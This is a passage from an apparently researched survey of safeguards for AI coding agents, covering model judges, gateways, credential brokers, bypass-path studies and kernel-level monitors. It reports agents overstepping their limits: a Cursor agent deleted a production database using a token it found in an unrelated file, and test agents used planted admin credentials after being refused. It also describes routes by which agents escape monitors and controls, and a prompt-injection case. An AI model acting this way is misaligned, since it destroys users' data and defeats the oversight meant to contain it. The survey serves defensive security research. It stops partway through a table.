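The check happens earlier than in AgentCore. A gateway intercepts the model's reply before the agent receives it and sends the proposed call, the rules and the conversation to the judge. If the judge rejects the call, the gateway replaces it with a denial message, so the harness has no call to execute. In Google's example, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, and the judge rejects one for $89. A Cedar rule would enforce that limit more reliably because it always returns the same result for the same input.

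A model is more useful where the decision depends on meaning. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a finance agent whose one rule restricts unreleased quarterly results to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the controller but blocks one to an outside investor. To apply this rule in ordinary code, a developer would need a way to recognise unreleased results in free text. When hidden text in a planning document then tells the agent to delete some drafts, the judge refuses because the user didn't ask for it, even though no rule mentions deletion.

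Google says the verdicts may vary because a language model gives them, and it advises customers to review them in a trial mode before enforcing them. The model has access only to the conversation, the instructions and the rules, so someone has to supply the date of the earnings announcement. It also doesn't evaluate streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, so an agent that uses streaming has an unmediated channel even if every rule is perfect. Google presents the feature as an addition to access controls, not a replacement for them.

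The judge also reads the chat history. If that includes text from documents or tools, an attacker may be able to address the judge as well as the agent. Anthropic removes tool results from what its classifier reads for this reason, but as a result the classifier sometimes can't determine whether the agent found a job's identifier in a search result or made it up.

### The case for human decisions

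In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian make the fullest argument against leaving such decisions to a model. They surveyed 21 products and 59 research papers and concluded that human participation is indispensable. But they also say that today's prompts turn users into "OK-button machines".

Their central claim is that a judge compares the agent's action with the user's request, and requests are imprecise. Someone who writes "fix this bug" hasn't said whether the agent may change the database. No model, however capable, can recover that from the text. They add that a judge built from a language model can be manipulated in the same ways as the agent it guards. A person who writes a rule or approves an action states an intention directly, so nobody has to infer it.

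They also appealed to industry practice. As of April 2026, they counted 15 products with approval prompts, 16 with configurable boundaries and 14 with written policies, but none with a deployed model that checks actions against the user's intent. That finding no longer holds. Ji and colleagues were already testing auto mode in early April. Codex has an automatic reviewer, Google's judge checks intent by default, and *Auto Mode*, a guide to the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a two-stage classifier much like Anthropic's. Claude Code's classifier is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. If convergence among companies counts as evidence, it now favors using a model to check actions.

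The argument about missing information is better supported. If it is right, a model judge should do well on actions that are wrong under any reading of the request and badly on those that are wrong only because of an unstated limit. The miss rates roughly fit this pattern. A more capable classifier might notice that a request is ambiguous, but it would still need to ask someone what was meant.

The claim that direct approval is more reliable is weaker. When a tester approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, the click is very little evidence of what the tester wants. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, and the same caution applies to software trained to predict them. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system that predicts users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy and suggest using it to draft policies. Where users approve nearly everything,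 a good predictor would learn to approve nearly everything too.

Wang, Li and Tian respond to the problem of fatigue by pointing to browser security warnings. Most people ignored the early warnings, and researchers then improved compliance by simplifying the language and showing fewer of them. Agents could similarly ask about fewer things and ask earlier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. People rejected 39% of plans, which is some evidence that they engage with that kind of question. But an agent that runs into an obstacle halfway through a task may do something the plan didn't mention.

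Companies that use auto mode mostly still leave a few decisions to people. The Gusto engineer checks production changes by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each code review that Claude writes for colleagues before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Reviewers who see only a few important requests ought to be more attentive than the paid testers were, but none of these companies has published measurements of reviewers' attention.

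## An agent that used a different route: the PocketOS database deletion

A person or a classifier can judge only the actions that are sent to them. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. The agent sent its request straight to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's interface checked that the request had a valid token, and the agent had found one in a file.

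### The deletion and its date

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, and found that its credentials didn't match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.
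3. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used a shell command to send one deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API). The volume was the production one, and Railway deleted it immediately. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*).

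The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's post, written on the Saturday, places it "yesterday afternoon" and describes 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also give the 24th. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, and the article also describes 23 April as one day before the incident. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, places the Monday recovery two days after the incident, but it was three days after.

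### What Railway confirmed

Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the main point. An agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume with no way to undo the deletion. The two accounts differ on several other points:

| | Crane's post | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Routine work in staging | Fixing "something unrelated" |
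| The token | Every token has full power, and customers can't limit it | This token had the widest access, but narrower ones existed |
| The backups | Deleted with the volume | Looked unavailable in the dashboard |
| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | All data recovered |

Railway could check the request and the token in its own records. Crane's account is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand and which rules it had been given. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

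Both were partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace or for one environment within a project, so Crane was wrong that customers couldn't limit them at all. But none of these types is limited to particular operations. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest token for managing them might have been able to delete the production volume. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread started by mariocodesforfun, a customer who asked about read-only access was told that a token inherits its user's role. A second account with a limited role might therefore have helped, though few people would think of creating one to manage domains.

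It is less clear what happened to the backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, which supports Crane's account. Abdelwahab writes that the request triggered further deletions that made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway now delays deleting backups as well. That change suggests the problem went beyond how the backups were displayed. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite, which customers don't control.

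Much of the press coverage was about the agent's "confession", a message in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but the agent wrote it after Crane demanded one, and Live Science points out that models can produce apologetic text to suit the person asking. The message is therefore weak evidence of the agent's reasons, and the deletion request the agent sent is a much better record of what it did.

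### Why the existing safeguards did not apply

The agent had rules against this kind of action. One rule, cited in its confession, forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule covers changes to code history, not cloud storage, but Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. He quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop destructive shell commands. His post doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether those guardrails failed or were never switched on.

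Stricter wording would probably not have helped much. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Most of the harm still occurred when a rule was repeated. A warning that named the specific hazard worked far better, cutting harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Crane couldn't have written such a warning because he didn't know that his domain token could delete a database.

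Railway's token set-up had contributed to that ignorance. Abdelwahab concedes that it didn't make the right scope obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He thought this standing credential was harmless, so he had no reason to hide it from the agent.

The remaining safeguard was a 48-hour window in which customers could restore a deleted volume, available since August 2025 according to Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025). The window applied to deletions made in the dashboard, but the API operation that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway's API guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, warned that this operation was permanent.

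Railway knew about the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had removed the wrong volume through the same operation and lost production data. The customer, antjanlaban, reported the loss in a post titled *Postgress volume lost*, and a Railway employee replied that API deletions bypassed the 48-hour window. The post doesn't mention an agent, so the customer's deletion may well have been a human mistake.

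In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the delay lacked complete mediation because Railway had attached it to the route people normally used instead of to the deletion itself. That was a reasonable way to protect people using the dashboard, but coding agents can use an API at least as easily.

### What Railway changed

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that volume deletions through the API could now also be undone for 48 hours. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, Railway confirmed that it had changed the same operation the agent called. Scripts and agents therefore get the 48-hour window without adopting a new tool.

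The changes to tokens have been more modest. Railway promised to make each token's level of access clearer, but its current documentation still lists no limits on what operations customers can perform with the tokens they create in the dashboard. Railway's *Access groups* page advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access, which helps only those who read the advice before storing the token.

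### The same deletion under four designs

PocketOS could have used several of the arrangements found in other systems. The table gives the likely effect of each on this particular deletion.

| Design | Effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on declared tools only | None | The rules permit the shell and don't examine its commands |
| A gateway, with the shell left open | None | The shell can reach Railway directly |
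| A broker, with no credentials in the agent's reach | Stops the deletion | No usable token remains in any file the agent can read |
| Delayed deletion at Railway | Makes the deletion reversible | The delay covers this operation and the backups, and someone notices in time |

#### Tool rules and gateways

Even if PocketOS had given the agent a set of Railway tools and forbidden the one that deletes volumes, the rule would not have applied to this deletion. The agent used a shell, which a coding agent needs for ordinary work.

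A rule that examined each shell command could have done better. Under default deny, a direct request to Railway would probably have matched no permit, so the harness would have refused it or asked Crane. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, requiring user confirmation prevented all the harm. But that presumably depends on the user answering correctly, and Claude Code's users approve almost every prompt. Checks that matched an action's text were weaker because rephrased attacks got past some of them.

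A gateway has the same problem if the shell can still reach the internet. One example is Railway's own server for agents, which issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent may reach, and offers a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is at most true of calls made through the server. If Crane had connected Cursor to the server and left the old token on his disk, the agent could have sent the same deletion request from its shell, and the server would have had no record of it.

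For the gateway to work, PocketOS would have had to block direct connections from the agent's environment to Railway. This is practical if the agent runs in its own container, but awkward on a developer's laptop, where the developer's own tools need the same connection. Open network access can also endanger outsiders. In a July 2026 test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with internet access on, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the incident, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines it further.

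#### A broker and the forgotten token

If only a broker had held PocketOS's Railway credentials, the deletion would have failed, because Railway refuses requests without a valid token. This protection depends on no other token remaining. A company moving to a broker would naturally start with the credentials it considers dangerous, and PocketOS thought the token the agent used could only manage domains. If that token had been left in place, the broker would not have prevented the deletion. Revoking every existing Railway token and issuing new ones only to the broker would be safer, since revocation disables all copies, including forgotten ones. Systematically listing the agent's possible routes would help find any that remain.

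Forgotten keys are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, of which 2,117 still worked. They don't always cause harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran with approvals turned off on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables, but the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. PocketOS may have looked equally safe before its database was deleted on 24 April.

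An experiment gives some idea of how often agents use credentials they come across. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models restricted access to test databases and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but in most trials they never saw it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. The agents mostly used it after a refusal, often to make a change that their own account couldn't make. No attacker was involved, and the agents were trying to finish their tasks, as Cursor apparently was.

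These rates come from small models and an analysis the researchers added after seeing the data, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude Opus would do the same. They suggest that cutting an agent's own permissions can lead it to use someone else's. In the one task designed to test this, the agents never found the planted credential, and in 127 of 288 trials they guessed at administrator accounts instead. The databases refused every guess. A restricted account is therefore much safer when the agent has no access to a stronger credential.

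#### Delayed deletion at the target

If the 48-hour delay had covered the API, it would not have stopped the agent. PocketOS might still have lost its database for a while, but Crane could have restored the volume himself. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so two days would have been enough time. The outage would probably have been far shorter than 30 hours.

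This safeguard doesn't depend on which agent is acting, what tools it has or where it got its token, so it works equally well for a hijacked agent, a faulty script and a person who picks the wrong volume. Kaya and colleagues found similar benefits inside databases. With default settings, Apache Cassandra did not permanently lose protected rows in any of 432 trials, because it takes a snapshot before emptying or dropping a table. MySQL and SQLite lost some in 15% of trials. The gap overstates the danger to live data, since more than half of the trials with losses, across all the databases, destroyed only a backup copy, and the test set-up prevented MySQL from using its change log to recover. When only original rows are counted, loss rates still ranged from zero on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey.

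A delay protects data only from the operations it covers. In May 2026, the Railway customer muckenhammer-create learned after replacing a volume that the grace period applied to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones (*Production Data Loss*). In July, another customer reattached a volume that was awaiting deletion and then couldn't open its files (*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*). An agent connected directly to the database could also delete every row and leave the volume in place, so the 48-hour window would never start. A delay also doesn't protect data that an agent has sent to someone else.

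A separate backup covers more of these cases if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Kaya and colleagues describe a February 2026 incident in which an agent working for DataTalks.Club destroyed a production database on AWS along with its automated snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally. PocketOS was similarly lucky, because during the outage Crane didn't know whether Railway had a copy he could recover.

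## Measuring which actions the checks see: guardscope

After PocketOS lost its database, it was easy to see that the agent's shell could reach Railway directly. Finding such a route beforehand requires a list of the ways an agent can act and a test of which ones each check covers. The November study *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which agent software can carry out an action, works out which kinds of runtime control would check each path, and tests some of the answers on running systems.

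### Fifteen paths in nine families

The harness runs some tools as functions inside its own process. A few of these only change values in memory, while others write files or open network connections. Other tools launch a separate program, which may finish before the tool call returns or keep acting in the background afterward.

Three of the nine families involve tool servers, such as those that use MCP. The harness can call a tool server over the network or on the same machine, and a tool can call a tool server as part of its own work (a wrapped call). The agent's programs can also connect to other machines without a tool server.

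An agent can hand work to another agent, or leave a job with a scheduler that runs it later. The last family contains effects that never pass through the harness's dispatcher. Aider, a coding assistant, reads edits from the model's reply and applies them, so there is no tool call to check. A tool server can also send a request to the harness, which reverses the usual direction.

The table gives predicted outcomes for four kinds of control. "Yes" means the path crosses a point where the control makes a decision, whether or not the decision is right. "Blocked" means something outside the policy, such as a firewall, closes the path.

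| Path | Gateway for remote tools | Gateway for all tools, other exits blocked | Check in the harness | Check in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that changes only the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| Program that finishes within the call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a remote tool server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server on the same machine (two paths) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
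| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Wrapped call; request to a tool server that isn't a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Effect taken from the model's text, with no tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Direct file or network operation by a tool; local go-between program; background process; request from a tool server to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |
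| Job left with a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
| Paths checked for certain | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

The study compares eight designs. The table merges three that place a check in the harness, because they cover the same paths. It leaves out an agent with no controls and a gateway that blocks other exits but handles only remote tools.

The only path a kernel check can't cover changes nothing outside the harness, so missing it does little harm. But the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles files, processes and connections without recording their purpose. A kernel check can detect that a process opened a particular file, but it can't identify the tool call that led to this or what the user wanted. A gateway, by contrast, can read the call's full arguments.

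### Where a check loses track of an action

A check in the harness decides on a call when the dispatcher receives it. If the call launches a program that finishes before the call returns, Toyoda and colleagues count everything the program does as covered by that decision. This is fairly generous, because a decision about a test command doesn't depend on what the project's test script contains. A background program keeps running after the call has returned, and its later actions produce no new tool calls, so the dispatcher has nothing to check. Scheduled jobs are even harder to trace, because the scheduler starts them and they aren't part of the harness's own processes.

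A gateway has a different weakness. It checks only the calls sent through it, so it can miss wrapped calls. Suppose a reporting tool gets its figures by calling a database's tool server. The harness checks the call to the reporting tool but not the call inside it. The gateway checks the inner call only if the reporting tool sends it through the gateway instead of contacting the tool server directly. That depends on how somebody wrote the reporting tool, and the gateway's administrator may never have read its code.

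Whether the checks still limit delegated work depends on whether the second agent inherits the first one's limits. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) tested this in a runtime that gives each sub-agent a copy of its parent's permission check and a shortened list of tools. With both protections on, the runtime blocked a forbidden action and hid all five tools that could have taken the sub-agent outside its limits, whereas with both off, the action went through and all five tools were visible. The test covered only one case per condition, so it illustrates the dependence but doesn't measure how often it causes problems.

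One "No" in the table seems too harsh. Toyoda and colleagues say that direct file operations escape every check in the harness, and they give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example. But Claude Code applies its rules to those tools before they run. Its check can't establish whether a tool's code then does only what the call declared, which is a small worry for a vendor's own editing tool but a large one for a plugin from a stranger.

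### Comparing the control's log with the kernel's record

guardscope first analyses a control's source code and predicts, for each path, whether the control can check it. The second stage measures what happens:

1. The software sets up an agent harness, the control and a separate sensor in the machine's kernel.
2. It sends one action that the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal.
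3. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No language model takes part, so every run is the same.
4. It compares the control's log with the sensor's record. An action that took effect without a logged decision counts as bypassed. A refusal counts only if the sensor confirms that nothing happened.

The sensor is necessary because a control can't log an action that never reaches it. The trial refusal in step 2 also matters because every action would look like a bypass if the gateway hadn't finished starting.

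The researchers ran every design on a harness called Pi. The gateway was the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the checks in the harness were Pi's own. For the kernel checks, they used the system from *ActPlane* (2026), one of several monitors that work below the tools.

The runs matched the predictions for the actions they included. In the simplest design, the gateway made decisions only on remote tool calls. The counts were identical when OpenClaw replaced Pi, which suggests that they reflect the gateway's position rather than something specific to one harness.

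A gateway and a harness check together covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, connecting directly to the network and reading credentials, took effect with no policy decision. ActPlane checked seven of those eight, allowing six and stopping one program at launch, but missed one network message and all seven tool calls. Its total of seven is well short of 13 paths in 15 because a kernel control covers only the kinds of event that its developers have connected it to.

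Together, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The network block in the stricter gateway designs stopped both direct connections in the set, so adding it would have blocked the remaining action. Nobody ran all three together, but combining them looks like a better use of effort than perfecting any one of them.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds information about each action but no coverage. That is right for the five paths that no such control checks, but their table suggests otherwise for the rest. A harness check covers five paths for certain, and the stricter gateway covers three and blocks a fourth. Together they would handle six, plus some of those marked "Depends".

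The 15 actions in the test exercise only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, local tool calls over one kind of connection, direct operations by a tool, and direct network connections. The entries for the other 11 paths, including background processes, wrapped calls and delegation, come from analysis alone. The kernel control, ActPlane, was also awkward to deploy because it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

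Even so, the method gives customers a way to check a vendor's claims. Microsoft (2026) announced its toolkit in April, describing a policy engine that intercepts every agent's actions before execution. When deployed as a plain gateway, the toolkit received only the remote tool calls. Developers can also build it into the agent's own software, so this result applies only to the gateway deployment. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is more cautious, classing the toolkit as application-layer software and recommending containers and network rules underneath. It also warns that the engine allows everything if nobody has loaded a policy, even though a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". guardscope's trial refusal would detect the missing policy.

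According to Toyoda and colleagues, most of the deployed systems they classified use designs with narrow coverage, and gateways form the largest group. They based most of these classifications on documentation and source code rather than on running the systems.

### aiAuthZ and three ways to close a bypass

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change the rules. Each user signs every message with a secret key. The gateway gives each tool call the permissions of whoever sent the latest verified message, so text that claims to come from the owner gives the agent no extra rights.

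In tests with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools switched on alongside the gateway. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

1. A configuration check. A program reads the runtime's settings and reports a failure if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's.
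2. A locked network exit. The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and it has no access to the host machine's files.
3. Credentials held only by the gateway. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real value after it has authorised the call.

The configuration check is the weakest because it recognises only the tools and runtimes its author thought of, and only when somebody runs it. The locked exit works without anyone knowing which tool might misbehave. A tool nobody thought of can still run, but it can't reach another machine or the host's files. Holding the credentials at the gateway protects remote systems even if the network has a gap, provided that, as with He and Yu's broker, the agent can't find another usable key.

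The strongest remedy, keeping the credentials only in the gateway, also requires changing the default setting. By default, the gateway only returns a verdict and the agent's runtime carries out the call, so a compromised runtime could ignore a refusal. Under the remedy, the gateway must also forward approved calls itself.

guardscope's categories don't suit this third remedy very well. None of its eight designs is a broker, and its results depend on whether a path crosses a check or a block. An agent might contact a cloud provider directly and have its request rejected for lack of a key. A count of unchecked connections would make that deployment look worse than it is.

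Kodathala's main result comes from testing 15 models on eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that this follows directly from the rules, which denied the dangerous tools to everyone except the owner.

A comparison on nine scenarios is more informative about the design. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version with the same kind of argument rules but no signed messages blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, so when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither model fell for the attacks even without a defence,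 so the gateway did more harm than good on this test.

These results all concern calls that the gateway or its policy engine received. There is less evidence about bypasses. The configuration check passed a locked-down set-up and failed one that still had overlapping tools. Kodathala reports no experiment in which an agent tried to get around the locked network or the credential store, although these are the two most important remedies.

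### What one uncovered route does to a guarantee

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, builds the limits of coverage into the guarantee. The system, CXI, is a gate that asks three questions about each action:

- Did every sensitive argument come from a source entitled to set it?
- Has a validator approved the exact effect?
- May the agent make this call now?

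The answers must all refer to the same fixed description of the action. For example, the log of a failed build can supply the path of the file to edit, once trusted code has validated the path, but the word "approved" in that log can't fill in the approval field.

CXI's guarantee covers only the routes that lead through the gate. If a deployment leaves a route outside, the guarantee still holds for the other routes but may be much less useful, because a company normally wants to protect a resource, such as its production branch, rather than a route. For example, if the gate covers the official tool for changing the branch but a helper program can also change it without going through the gate, the branch is still exposed.

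Santos-Grueiro therefore lists seven groups of effects, each with a bypass check: files, launched programs, network requests, code repositories, stored memory, delegation, and software packages with their automated builds. The file check is to confirm that the system either denies direct access or sends it through the gate. The delegation check covers a less obvious route, in which an agent copies untrusted text into a comment and another program reads the comment and acts on it. The text was harmless data at the first gate, so the second program needs its own gate.

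In 400 coding episodes, the agents completed 231 tasks safely and no unauthorised action got through the gate. That count covers only actions that reached the gate, so it would not include an unauthorised action taken by another route. Most of the 169 other episodes ended because the model's output was unreadable or nobody had authorised the effect. In 35, the gate authorised the action but the agent failed the task.

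Writing the policies was also error-prone. An audit of 24 kinds of endpoint produced 18 findings, half of them serious. Some concerned content that could change a system's behaviour but that the policy had not marked as such. Santos-Grueiro reports that by the end none still blocked the use of the policies, but advises that policies written by others need their own review.

### Eleven bypasses in 1,628 tests

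Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, went looking for bypasses in their own system, SpecHarness. It turns a task's written instructions into requirements that software can check, and accepts the task as finished only when there is evidence that the agent has met them. Some requirements call for stopping a wrong action in advance, which works only if the agent has no other way to cause the same effect. They define an action $a$ as closed if

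$$\text{Closed}(a) \iff \forall \pi:\ \pi \sim a \Rightarrow \text{Governed}(\pi, a) \vee \text{Denied}(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is any path available to the agent, and $\pi \sim a$ means that the path can produce the same effect as $a$. Every such path must either go through the check for $a$ or be shut.

To find out which actions qualify, the researchers mapped the agent's tools, the programs it can launch and the places where it can store files. They then ran 1,628 test cases:

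| What the cases tested | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed requests | 220 | 0 |
| Permission tokens with the wrong scope | 220 | 0 |
| Expired permission tokens | 220 | 0 |
| Alternate paths | 176 | 2 |
| Fallback paths | 176 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Launched programs | 132 | 4 |
| Total | 1,628 | 11 |

The first four groups produced no bypasses in 880 cases. All 11 bypasses came from the other 748 cases, which mostly test different ways of reaching the same effect. Launched programs had the highest bypass rate, at 3%. A team that tested only whether its check refuses bad requests would have found no bypasses.

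All 11 bypasses were on routes that Li and colleagues then excluded from their no-bypass claim. The remaining routes have no known bypasses, but this is partly because the researchers excluded any route that failed. New tests of the remaining routes would be stronger evidence, but the paper doesn't report any.

After the exclusions, SpecHarness could enforce 110 of its 250 mandatory requirements (44%) by checking actions in advance. For the other 140, the agent acts in an isolated workspace and the system checks the result before accepting it. This is a sensible fallback for a file the agent can rewrite, but it wouldn't work for a payment or a sent message, where the harm is done before the check.

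### Paths that nobody listed

The formula for a closed action refers to every available path, but a test can cover only the paths someone has identified. A path that nobody identified gets no test cases, so the test can't reveal a bypass through it, and the 1,617 cases that went well provide no evidence about it. Li and colleagues exclude undeclared outside channels from their guarantee for this reason. Anderson's panel objected to testing by hired attackers on much the same grounds.

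guardscope's list has this limit as well. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it by comparing proposals with two AI models until they all agreed. That is a reasonable way to catch omissions, but it can't prove that none remain. The web-fetching and code-execution tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers don't obviously fit any of the 15 paths. A sensor in the customer's kernel would record only a connection to Anthropic.

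A test can also cover a route without showing that actions taken by that route reach the check. Yu tested Metis's permission check with one permitted and one forbidden action for each of five routes, including a built-in file tool, the shell and a plugin. All ten answers were right. But the test called the check directly and carried out no actions, so it shows that the check answers consistently whichever route a request comes from, and leaves open whether every route calls it.

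Maps also go out of date, because a new plugin, an updated harness or another tool server can add a path the day after an audit. Kodathala recommends running the configuration check automatically whenever the software changes. Bypass tests should run then too. Between audits, a locked network exit and a gateway that alone holds the credentials give some protection against paths nobody has thought of.

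## Checking below the tools: Tether, AgentBouncer and Kairos

A new plugin can let an agent act in a way nobody has listed, but the plugin still needs the operating system to open a file or use the network. Programs do this through system calls, which *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes as the only legal interface to the kernel. An agent with a shell can run thousands of programs and write new ones, but they all depend on the same few hundred system calls. A check at this level therefore covers many more of an agent's paths than a check on its tools, as guardscope's analysis found.

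Three research systems from late 2026 check an agent's actions below the level of its tools. Tether and AgentBouncer examine system calls, while Kairos examines the files and network requests that leave a virtual machine. All three can stop actions that a tool call doesn't reveal, but they have to infer what those actions mean from evidence that is much less informative than the call itself.

### One build command and its effects

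Suppose a coding agent asks to run `make build`, which compiles a project. The tool call contains only that command. But someone has tampered with one of the project's dependencies, and the build runs that dependency's code.

| What the programs ask the operating system to do | Part of a normal build? |
|---|---|
| Read the source files | Yes |
| Start the compiler | Yes |
| Write the compiled program | Yes |
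| Read a file of passwords | No |
| Connect to an outside server and send it the passwords | No |

A check on the tool call would probably approve this build, as would a careful person reading an approval prompt, because the same command was harmless yesterday. The last two rows become visible only once the build is running.

### Tether: labels that follow the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each shell command first and then decides whether to keep its effects. The command runs in a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes don't reach the real files. A tracing program records the system calls, and a proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether translates these records into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If its policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes, and otherwise it discards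 them.

Their running example has three commands:

1. The agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub.
2. It copies the company's confidential inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again, using exactly the same command as in step 1.

Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. It gives every file $a$ a label $\sigma(a)$, and copying a file passes its label on. In simplified form:

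$$\text{copy}(a, b):\ \sigma(b) \leftarrow \sigma(a) \qquad\quad \text{upload}(a):\ \text{allow only if } \sigma(a) \sqsubseteq \text{Public}$$

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more sensitive than". After step 2 the report has the inventory's label, Sensitive, so the upload fails.

This one rule works however many times the agent copies the inventory. Dogwood, the extension that lets AWS's Cedar rules depend on earlier calls, searches a log of past events instead, so each length of chain needs its own pattern. With $m$ kinds of copying action and chains of up to $k$ copies, an administrator would need

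$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. Three kinds of copying and chains of up to four copies would take 120 patterns, and a fifth copy would evade them all.

The agent has a label too. When a command prints a file's contents, they enter the model's context, and whatever the agent writes or sends afterwards carries that file's label. A direct copy from one file to another doesn't change the agent's label, because the model never receives the contents.

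System calls don't show which data went where. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed from the first to the second. This is safer, but it causes mistaken refusals. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks its later actions.

#### What the proofs cover

The policy in the tests has 24 rules and permits any action that no rule forbids. If a task adds a list of permitted hosts, Tether refuses connections to all others. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy in Lean, using a language model to help write the proofs. One property is that no sequence of permitted actions can send data labelled Secret to an outside host.

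These proofs are about the 11 actions, so they apply to a real machine only if Tether's translation from system calls misses nothing and the kernel, tracing program, temporary file layer and proxy all work correctly. To test the translation, the researchers generated random chains of file operations and had an agent attack the system on ten tasks. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third. One gap they fixed involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

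#### What the tests cover

The main evaluation replays recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, which cover system administration and software engineering. They contributed 344 runs with attacks and 1,590 without. The evaluation also tests an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode on the same runs for comparison.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
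|---|---|---|
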